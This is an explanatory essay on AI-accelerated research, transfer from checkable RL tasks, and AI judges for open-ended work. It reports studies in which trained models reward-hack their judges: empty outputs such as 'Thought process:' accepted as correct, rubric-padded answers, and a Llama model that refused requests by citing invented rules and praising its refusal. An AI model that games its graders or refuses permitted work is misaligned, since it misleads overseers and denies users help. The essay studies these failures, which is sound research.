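Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 20.8 days, about 4.8 times faster. If AI speeds up 95 days' worth of the work instead, the project takes 5.95 days, about 17 times faster.

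| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 10 times faster | That part 100 times faster | That part instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The last column is the limit, 1/(1 − f). Ord says that until the 20th century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation, which calculators then took over. By Amdahl's law, calculators could at most have doubled the speed of their work.

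Kapoor and Narayanan use the law to argue that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts suited to AI would speed up the whole only slightly. AI would have to leave about half of the work untouched for the overall speed-up to be no more than twofold. Anthropic also cites the law, but describes setting directions as a single-digit percentage of the work. If AI did everything else a hundred times faster, the work as a whole would go 10 to 50 times faster. They therefore disagree mainly about how much of the work AI can speed up.

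Anthropic's percentage probably leads to too high an estimate of the speed-up, because setting directions isn't the only slow part of research. Researchers also wait for experiments to run, and writing the code faster doesn't speed up the chips. If directions took 5% of the time and waiting took another 25%, speeding up the rest a hundredfold would make research only 3.3 times faster overall. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where staff can't review code as fast as Claude helps produce it. Its employees also have far more new ideas than the company can pursue, which suggests that choosing among ideas now takes more effort.

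The work that AI leaves to people may also become slower. Ord points out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to AI doesn't gain the understanding that comes from doing it. Some ideas come to people during breaks or sleep, which AI doesn't speed up.

Anthropic's reply is that gains compound even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, because each researcher can steer far more work than before. Amdahl's law implies that progress would stay faster than before but would not keep accelerating. If AI can help with 80% of the work, making that part ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 3.6, and making it a hundred times faster raises the factor to 4.8. Speeding up that part further can never raise the factor above 5.

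For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more of the remaining work. Raising its share from 80% to 95% increases the overall speedup from 4.8 times to 16.8 times. Anthropic is trying to hand over more code review by having Claude check every proposed change for defects. But the remaining work also includes choosing research directions, so the gains can't keep compounding unless AI acquires some of the judgement that Anthropic, in its reply, assumes it lacks.

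Anthropic adds that organisations may get better at finding and fixing their bottlenecks. Narayanan gives a precedent for slower change in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on* (2026). Factory owners who only replaced their steam engines with electric generators gained little, and it took 40 years to work out how to rearrange factories around electric power. An AI company can reorganise much faster than a whole economy, so the precedent is a better guide to how AI will affect other industries than to AI research.

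Ord reports that his colleague Tom Davidson thinks the most likely result of recursive self-improvement is about five years of AI progress in one year, followed by a plateau. Ord calls the figure guesswork, but says repeating the last five years of progress in a single year would be very disruptive.

### Toner's middle position

Toner's best guess is that developers will find ways to grade answers automatically in some new areas, but that these will cover only a small proportion of what people want AI to do. She expects skill gained on checkable tasks to carry over to much of the remaining work. A model with enough practice on such tasks might need only a small hand-made dataset, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples, to become excellent in a new area.

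How much this would achieve depends on how broad an area one dataset can cover. A single dataset might cover managing an online business, or developers might need separate ones for booking flights and scheduling meetings. Toner doesn't know which is more likely. For research, one collection of examples might cover judgement in general, or every specialism might need its own, which could be out of date before it was finished.

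The cost of expert-written examples looks manageable if a few broad datasets are enough. At a full day per example, one expert would need about four and a half working years to prepare a thousand. No company could pay for a day of expert time on each of the millions of attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. But a model that only imitated experts' research decisions might not surpass the experts. To do so, it would need feedback on its own decisions.

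Feedback for training could come from ordinary use. Users could mark each of an agent's tasks as a success or a failure, and developers could train the next model on those ratings. When Toner described this idea, o3 was new, and she thought agents weren't yet useful enough for developers to collect such data at scale. Coding agents are now heavily used. Users can usually tell within hours whether a program works, but they usually can't tell that quickly whether an agent chose a good research question.

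### What each view predicts

Both views expect AI to write more code, make training programs faster and complete longer software tasks, so progress of this kind would not help decide between them. Anthropic says that if current trends hold, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks, but this would be weak evidence for either view if most of those tasks had automatic tests. A gap of a year or two between progress on checkable tasks and progress on open-ended research would also be consistent with both views. They differ more clearly on whether the gap closes and what it takes to close it.

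| Evidence | If research follows | If research lags |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verdicts on new questions with no agreed score | Experts accept more of the work with each generation of models | Experts go on rejecting most of it while scores on checkable tasks rise |
| Models trained mainly on checkable tasks | Research judgement improves as well | Gains stay close to the tasks used in training |
| Work left to people in AI laboratories | People choose fewer of the directions and overrule fewer of the models' choices | People spend most of their time choosing directions and judging results |
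| Pace of AI progress | It keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work | It rises and then levels off near the limit set by the slow parts |

If Toner is right, a model that is poor at judging research in some field should improve sharply after training on a modest number of expert examples from that field. Her expectation would look too hopeful if the model needed hundreds of thousands of examples or if the improvement disappeared in a neighbouring specialism, and too cautious if the model needed no examples from the field at all.

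The pace of progress will be the hardest of these to interpret, because a shortage of chips or electricity could slow it even if models had excellent judgement. Expert verdicts on new questions are more direct evidence, and Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat their study regularly with new models. Ord's view will take longer to test. 80,000 Hours reports that if extremely powerful AI hasn't arrived by the early or mid-2030s, he would take that as a sign that further conceptual breakthroughs may be needed.

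## Does skill carry over from checkable tasks to others?

Toner expects skill gained on checkable tasks to carry over to much open-ended work. Experiments on small models have found that some skill carries over from mathematics to ordinary conversation, but the effect levelled off early, and none of the experiments tested performance on research.

### Habits that could carry over

Some of the habits a model learns from mathematics have little to do with numbers. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four: checking intermediate results, backtracking from failed approaches, dividing a problem into smaller goals, and working backwards from the desired result. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example,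 a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Both models started out poor at the puzzle. After training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Qwen had shown the habits before training, especially checking and backtracking, while Llama mostly had not. When the researchers gave Llama worked examples of the habits before training, it caught up with Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help.

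The habits therefore mattered more than the correct solutions, and a researcher needs all four. But reinforcement learning strengthens only the habits that earn rewards on the training task. When Llama started with all four, training on Countdown strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two, one of which is dividing a problem into smaller goals. That habit matters much more in a month-long project than in a puzzle with four numbers, so training on short puzzles could fail to develop a habit that research depends on.

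### Why finished models are poor evidence

A model that is good at both mathematics and essays may have trained on both. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes a shift towards training that combines checkable and uncheckable tasks, and the leading companies don't disclose the mix they use. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these companies' best models how much skill carried over from checkable tasks to others.

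DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 671 billion parameters, is one of the few large models whose reinforcement learning used only automatic checkers. It scored 24.7% on the preference benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 87.6% for the finished DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained with reward models. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that training on reasoning had a limited effect on such benchmarks. But without the base model's score, we can't tell how much the checkers contributed to the 24.7%.

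### An experiment that separates prompts from rewards

Most comparisons between the two kinds of training change both the tasks and the scoring method. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. They used the same algorithm to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had learned only to predict text, on 5,000 prompts each. Each copy's prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

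For the first two sets, the reward came from either a checker that compared the final answer with an answer key or a reward model that scored the whole response without access to the key. Chat requests have no answer key, so only the reward model could score them. The table gives the results in per cent. MATH500 contains competition problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compared the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

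| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

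### Carry-over that levels off

Training on mathematics problems with a checker made the model much better at conversation. Its gain was 45% as large as the gain from training on chat on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% as large on Arena-Hard. But most of the improvement came early. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.2% after five passes through the mathematics problems, and ten more passes added less than three points. Over the same ten passes, the chat-trained model's score rose from 42.4% to 61.2%.

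Training on more checkable questions doesn't seem to raise the limit. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3%.

Part of the early gain probably came from learning to finish an answer, not from reasoning skill. The starting model had never learned to hold a conversation, and 25.6% of its Arena-Hard answers ran on until they hit the length limit. After training on mathematics, only 3.2% did. Learning to finish an answer improves almost any score, but it would not help a model that can already converse.

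A second experiment supports this explanation. Yin and colleagues repeated the training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. Training on mathematics with a checker raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1%. However, the mathematics training added only about three points on MATH500, so Llama may have gained little skill that could carry over.

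The gap between the two kinds of training also appears with a larger Qwen model and with a different judge. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on mathematics with a checker raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.2% to 35.6%, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 63.6%. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge for the 4-billion-parameter models, the scores fell to 8.9% for mathematics and 21.9% for chat, but the order stayed the same. The chat-trained model also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting.

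### Better mathematics without an answer key

More surprisingly, chat training with no answer key raised the MATH500 score to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% from training on mathematics problems with a checker. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Replacing the checker with the reward model on the same mathematics problems also made little difference, with a score of 78.8%.

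This fits poorly with a simple version of verifier's law. If checkability determines how easily a model learns a task, training with a checker should have a clear advantage in mathematics, where checking is easiest. On the harder AIME problems, the checker-trained version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.3% and the chat-trained version 11.7%, but in the 8-billion-parameter model the chat-trained version led, with 15.7% to 13.5%. Both gaps are weak evidence, since two runs of another of the study's recipes differed by 1.5 points.

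Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may recognise some correct reasoning. If so, it would work as a rough checker, and the result would show only that useful rewards don't have to come from an answer key.

Another possibility is that the model could already solve many of these problems and needed little help to do so consistently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Memorization may explain part of the difference. When given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.

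*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B, from the model family that Yin and colleagues mainly used. An analysis of their models' errors found fewer reasoning mistakes as well as better formatting, but it can't rule out memorization because a memorized answer also counts as correct. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Accurate checking may therefore matter more on unfamiliar problems than the MATH500 scores suggest. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled, partly because the studies it compares used different models and settings.

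The runs were also short, at about 61,000 attempts each, compared with about 5.3 million in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. A reward model may work as well as a checker for bringing out existing skill in a short run but fail in a long one, once the model being trained learns to exploit it. DeepSeek limited its use of preference rewards to 400 steps for this reason. The results therefore suggest that early gains in mathematics don't require a checker, though a checker may still let training continue for much longer.

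### Carry-over between subjects with answer keys

A larger model showed wider carry-over from mathematics, but under easier conditions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning with answer keys raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 29.7% to 40.6%, and its score on a planning test from 10.7% to 65.4%. Its average score on four tests that need little reasoning rose from 45.7% to 53.2%.

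More than half of that last gain came from a single test of questions about a passage, on which the starting model had scored only 10%. Instruction-following hardly improved, from 69.2% to 70.0%. All the tests measured accuracy, so the study shows that skill can carry over between checkable subjects, which is a smaller step than carrying over to open-ended work. Results vary even between checkable subjects. The science score on GPQA Diamond rose from 42.6% to 57.7% in this study, but stayed at 43.4% when Yin and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a checker.

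Whether skill carried over depended heavily on the training method. Huan and colleagues also trained copies of the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. Mathematics scores rose, but the average on the four tests that need little reasoning fell to 29.0% in one version and 21.1% in the other. This may explain why, in most of the 20 or more public reasoning models they examined, gains in mathematics had not carried over to other areas.

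*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports experiments in which reinforcement learning mostly restored abilities that the model had lost during imitation training. Some apparent carry-over in models trained both ways may therefore be recovery. Recovery can't explain the gains in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had no imitation training between text prediction and reinforcement learning.

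### Reasoning about everyday requests

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether long reasoning is useful outside mathematics. They used a reward model to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on chat requests, one that reasoned before each answer and one that didn't. The version that reasoned scored 54.0% on AlpacaEval 2, and the other scored 48.4%. When they trained a Llama model in a similar way, its reasoning came to resemble a good writer's planning. It listed the constraints, grouped related ideas and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan.

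Other researchers had trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and their public model scored 35.4% on the same benchmark, far above the starting model's 4.5% but well below the chat-trained version. On a creative-writing test, however, the two trained models scored almost the same, 53.2% and 54.0%. Their training differed in more than the prompts and rewards, so these figures are weaker evidence than the experiment by Yin and colleagues. They are still consistent with its findings that training on mathematics can improve conversation and that training on conversation usually improves it more.

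### What training with a checker can make worse

When a checker scores only the final answer, training doesn't directly reward other qualities, such as readable reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it harder to read. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

Role-playing can suffer in the same way. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, found that RLVR raised a model's average MATH500 score from 42.5% to 46.8% across a range of assigned characters, but lowered its consistency in a role-playing test from 3.19 to 3.06. They explain the loss with a simplified model in which each answer has a style. If μ is the chance that reasoning in a given style reaches the right answer, training multiplies that style's share of the answers by a factor proportional to

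1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)μ

where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a model uses a formal style and a childlike style equally often, and they lead to the right answer 80% and 20% of the time. If e^(1/β) is 11, the factors are 9 and 3, so the formal style's share rises from 50% to 75%. The checker never scores style, but it favours whichever style tends to come with correct answers.

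The drop in consistency was small, and Oh and colleagues could reverse it by assigning the model various characters during its mathematics training. Consistency then rose to 3.41, and the MATH500 average was 47.1%. Training the model to imitate correct answers lowered consistency to 2.53, a larger drop than RLVR caused.

Other losses would matter more in research. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that models may become less willing to decline a question, less accurate about their own confidence, and worse at following instructions through a long response. If a checker gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", a model has reason to guess because guessing can't lower its score. A model that always guesses would be a poor judge of which research results to trust. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding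 a model for declining when it should.

The order of training also affects which skills a model keeps. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat first and then on mathematics with a checker, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. The reverse order produced the best MATH500 score of their 4-billion-parameter models, 83.2%, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) nevertheless puts preference training first, because it makes responses shorter and less repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning in the mathematics training that follows.

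### How to test carry-over to research

These experiments are very different from research work. Yin and colleagues tested single replies from small models, without extended reasoning or long agent tasks, and used AI judges to score the conversations. If a judge prefers a model's hotel advice to GPT-4's, that is very weak evidence that the model is good at choosing research questions.

A better experiment would start with a large model that can already converse and follow instructions, so that gains from learning to finish an answer would not be mistaken for carry-over. The developer would train one copy further on mathematics and code with automatic checkers, and another on conversation with a reward model, using the same amount of computing power for each. A third copy would be trained on a few hundred research decisions by experts, to test Toner's guess that a small dataset is enough.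 All three would then be compared with the original model.

Each model would then pick one experiment from each pair of proposed AI experiments that nobody had yet run. Researchers would run both, so they would also learn the result of the rejected experiment, which usually stays unknown. If the task were to pick the experiment that improved a small model more, about 200 pairs would usually be enough to distinguish a model that was right 60% of the time from one that was guessing. Detecting a difference of a few percentage points between two of the trained copies would take many more pairs.

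Repeating the test at several stages of training would show whether research judgement keeps improving with practice on checkable tasks or levels off, as conversational skill did. A company could run a cheaper version by testing the copies of its models that it already saves before and after that training. Both versions would measure only how well a model chooses experiments for a goal someone else has set. To test how well models choose goals, experts would have to compare the models' proposed questions without knowing which model wrote them, then follow research on the chosen questions long enough to see the results.

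## Can a machine grade open-ended work?

Experts could compare a few hundred research questions, but they could not grade the millions of attempts in a long training run. Developers who want to train models directly on open-ended work therefore need a substitute for an automatic checker. Most substitutes use an AI judge with something to grade against, such as a reference answer or a list of criteria. Several have produced measurable gains, but a judge that grades ordinary answers well may grade badly once a model has trained against it.

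### Comparing an answer with a reference

Matching programs are especially unreliable when answers are equations, sets or matrices, which people can write in many equivalent forms. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 answers that a common matching program and OpenAI's o3 model graded differently. People who checked these answers agreed with o3 on 94% of them.

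They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems with answers of this kind. Its average score across several benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 31.8% when gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compared each answer with the reference. The score rose to only 16.3% with the matching program, and fell to 9.5% with a small judge built for such comparisons, even though that judge had agreed with people on 83% of the disputed answers.

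The small judge had accepted right answers about as often as gpt-oss-120b, but 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for gpt-oss-120b. Training may have reinforced those wrong answers, which would explain the drop. On competition problems, which mostly have short numerical answers, scores were nearly the same with all three graders, between 28.7% and 30.5%.

A judge model can accept a response with no content even when it has been given the right answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution", which its judge accepted. The researchers then gave various judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space and a colon. On one set of questions, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 29% of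 the time and Llama 3 70B 73% of the time, compared with 3% for OpenAI's o1 and less than 1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

This fault was fairly easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentences, labelled them as wrong and added them to a judge's training examples. Two judges trained this way rejected the empty responses almost every time, though the larger one still accepted a lone comma about 5% of the time on one set of questions. The smaller one also agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. But the researchers knew about the fault only because a training run had exposed it.

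A long piece of writing rarely matches a reference as a whole, but it can share features with one. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the key points of a reference text and pick out short keywords for each. During training, a program looks for those keywords in the new answer. For each key point, it finds the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, then divides the number of keywords in that series by the number in the longer of the two keyword lists. If the reference has "bacteria", "resistance" and "full course", and the answer has only "bacteria" and "full course", the score is 2/3. The program averages these scores over all the key points. Other small programs check style, such as length and formatting, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores.

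Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.8 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 37.3 with a reward model and 37.2 with an AI judge that used rubrics. The starting model scored 11.6, but training it to imitate the same number of reference answers raised that to 36.3, so most of the improvement was available without any grading. Grading takes little compute because the method needs no judge during training. However, matching keywords can miss contradictions, since "resistance rises" and "resistance falls" contain the same keyword.

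*Auditable-Choice Reframing Unlocks RL-Based Verification for Open-Ended Tasks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns open-ended tasks into choices with a checkable answer. The model reads a request and two replies, and has to pick the reply that the dataset marks as better. Half of the training used such choices and half used a reward model. This raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 32.7 to 38.7, while training with the reward model alone reached 36.3. A choice between two proposed experiments would fit this format well, but somebody would first have to find out which experiment was better.

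### Dividing quality into points

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into rewards in four steps:

1. A strong language model reads a request and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
3. The model in training writes 16 answers, and an AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
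4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight. GRPO then uses the result as the reward.

If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

An answer key is then a rubric with a single criterion. In a variant that worked better, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark from 1 to 10.

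The researchers compared this training with a version in which the judge gave marks without a rubric. With rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B had relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the medical gain may come from Qwen learning to write what that judge scores highly. The science gain is smaller but more convincing, because GPQA Diamond has an answer key.

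A further experiment separated the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the trained model scored 23.9% when its judge had neither. It scored 31.7% with the reference answer alone, 32.0% with a rubric that a model wrote without seeing the reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric based on the reference answer. Human-written rubrics gave 34.8%. The best results therefore depended on already having a good answer, which is rare in research.

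### A rubric for a research summary

In a hypothetical study, researchers randomly assign 40 students to nap or stay awake, and then test their memory. On average, the students who napped recall 14 of 30 words and the others recall 12. The difference could easily be due to chance.

A weak summary might read: "Can a nap improve memory? Researchers assigned 40 students at random to nap or stay awake. The nappers recalled 14 of 30 words and the others 12, which proves that napping works. The result may not apply to older people, so future studies should include them."

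A good summary might read: "To see whether a nap improves memory, researchers randomly assigned 40 students to nap or stay awake. The nappers recalled 14 of 30 words and the others recalled 12. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that naps help."

The table grades both with a reasonable-looking rubric that uses the weights chosen by Gunjal and colleagues.

| Criterion | Weight | Weak summary | Sound summary |
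|---|---|---|---|
| States the research question | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the result for both groups | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | Yes |
| Describes the method | 0.7 (important) | Yes | Yes |
| Discusses whether the result applies to other people | 0.7 (important) | Yes | No |
| Suggests further research | 0.3 (optional) | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving medical advice | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes | Yes |
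| **Score** | 4.6 | **100%** | **78%** |

The weak summary gets full marks although its conclusion is wrong. If the rubric's author adds an essential criterion, that the summary must say whether the difference could be due to chance, both summaries score 4.6 out of 5.6, or 82%. The weak summary loses as many points for its wrong conclusion as the sound one loses for leaving out two less important remarks. Giving zero to any summary with a false conclusion would separate them, but the judge would have to recognise the false conclusion, which may take as much expertise as writing the summary.

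### Higher scores and worse answers

Training makes this weakness much more serious because it reinforces whatever earns a high score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training raised answers' coverage of the required points by five percentage points. Their appropriateness, which the rubric did not score, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Two judge models without a rubric then compared answers from before and after training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the earlier answers in about two-thirds of the pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in nearly all.

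A better judge does not solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a medical training run with a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The rubric rewarded answers for including the listed points, so training could make answers less accurate, less relevant and longer to include more of them.

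The judge's biases also affect the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of an answer's real quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The biases include favouring long answers, flattery and claims within the answer that it is correct. If padding raises the score more than an extra fact does, the model being trained will learn to pad its answers.

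Developers can look for this by having a stronger judge grade the same answers, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 training steps. If one judge just gives higher scores than the other, the gap between their scores stays the same. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning to raise its score with the training judge without improving its answers. *Rubric Dropout* reduces the problem by leaving out some of the criteria at random at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. Repairing the rubric is the more direct remedy for cases like the nap study, because leaving out criteria can't add one that nobody thought of.

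Adding checkable tasks might also prevent training from going wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards did better than either alone. But *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a developer's report on a model for Indian languages, found that training against a judge improved knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but made the model worse at replying in the language the user had asked for. Mixing checkable rewards back in did not fix this.

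### Judges that reason before they grade

Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reward Reasoning Model* that an AI judge may do better if it reasons at length before giving a score. Developers can train such a judge by RLVR, using examples whose right verdict they already know. Aggarwal and colleagues did this and then had the judge compare several answers at a time to produce rewards for another model. They report that this worked better than ordinary reward models or matching programs in both mathematics and instruction following. Training the judge on answers from the model it would grade also made it more useful than the much larger gpt-oss-120b, which had no such training.

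In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training continues for longer. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained other models using the smaller judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

When the small judge scored answers without reasoning, it eventually gave most models scores close to 9, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b ended well below their peak. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Giving the judge a rubric for each request raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but did not prevent the fall. The scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising with a reasoning judge, even though its agreement was almost the same, at 89.3. Agreement on a fixed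 set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training.

The rising scores did not mean better answers, however. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama model that had trained against a reasoning judge. In all of them, the model refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and then praised its own refusal. Such answers also got high ratings from GPT-4.1, the judge for the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the Llama model scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Two other models the researchers trained did not do as well on that benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model. But gpt-oss-120b still accepted such answers after its instructions were changed to warn about them.

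Comparing two judges, as *Rubric Dropout* does, would have missed this failure because both gave high scores. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed it at once. The rubric experiments also used stronger AI judges instead of experts, so they could have missed any fault that all the judges overlooked.

### Written proofs as a test case

Grading a written proof takes more judgement than checking an answer against a key, but mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is sound. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each of the six problems is worth seven points, and a mark scheme sets out how many points partial progress earns. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI judges on university-level proofs, two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts gave full credit for any sound proof, even if its method differed from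 the reference solution's.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades to train a model that writes them. Experts first marked a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grading model then learned to list a proof's faults and give the proof a mark. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its mark and the expert's.

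This reward gives a grader full credit for the right mark on a flawed proof, even if the grader invented the flaws it reported. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the mark. With this feedback, the checking model's average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's marks remained as accurate as before.

The model that writes proofs also had to grade its own work. Its reward was

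R = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The second term is high only if the model scores its own proof accurately and gives sound reasons for the score. A model that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if its self-assessment is fully accurate and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. If the proof deserves 0.5, an accurate self-assessment brings the total to 0.62, while a perfect rating brings it to at most 0.50. This scoring therefore rewards the model for finding its own mistakes, and rewards it most for correcting them.

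As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for experts to find. DeepSeek had the grader examine each new proof many times, then had the checking model review every reported fault. If enough reports of a fault held up, the proof received the lower mark. If none did, it received full marks. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced expert marking entirely.

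Experts then marked the finished system's best proofs. DeepSeek reports that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the highest human score was 90. The system started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Each problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. Because human experts marked the final proofs, this is the best evidence that a machine can grade work without an answer key well enough to train a strong model.

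Later work has made such grading cheaper. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive open models matched the reference pass-or-fail verdicts as well as leading models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Accepting a proof only when every judgement was favourable let through fewer wrong proofs than a majority vote did, but rejected more correct ones.

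AI judges still tend to mark proofs too generously. *QEDBENCH* found that this generosity was much larger than any preference for proofs by models from the judge's own family. In training with GRPO, a grader that adds the same amount to every mark does no harm, because the method subtracts the group's average mark. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trained a small model to write proofs, therefore ignored constant differences in strictness when it compared possible graders. A grader that is generous mainly to wrong proofs does harm training, and even constant generosity matters to someone who wants to know whether a proof is right.

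Grading also becomes harder outside competitions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a grading method that needs both a mark scheme and a model solution, and notes that reviewers of new theorems usually have neither. DeepSeek's grader needs no model solution, but it was trained on competition problems, which have known solutions and require little specialist knowledge. A proof of a new theorem may run to a hundred pages and rely on results that few people know well.

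### Whether checking is easier than producing

DeepSeek's method works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Many developers assume more broadly that judging work is easier than producing it, which Zhao and colleagues call a widely recognised principle.

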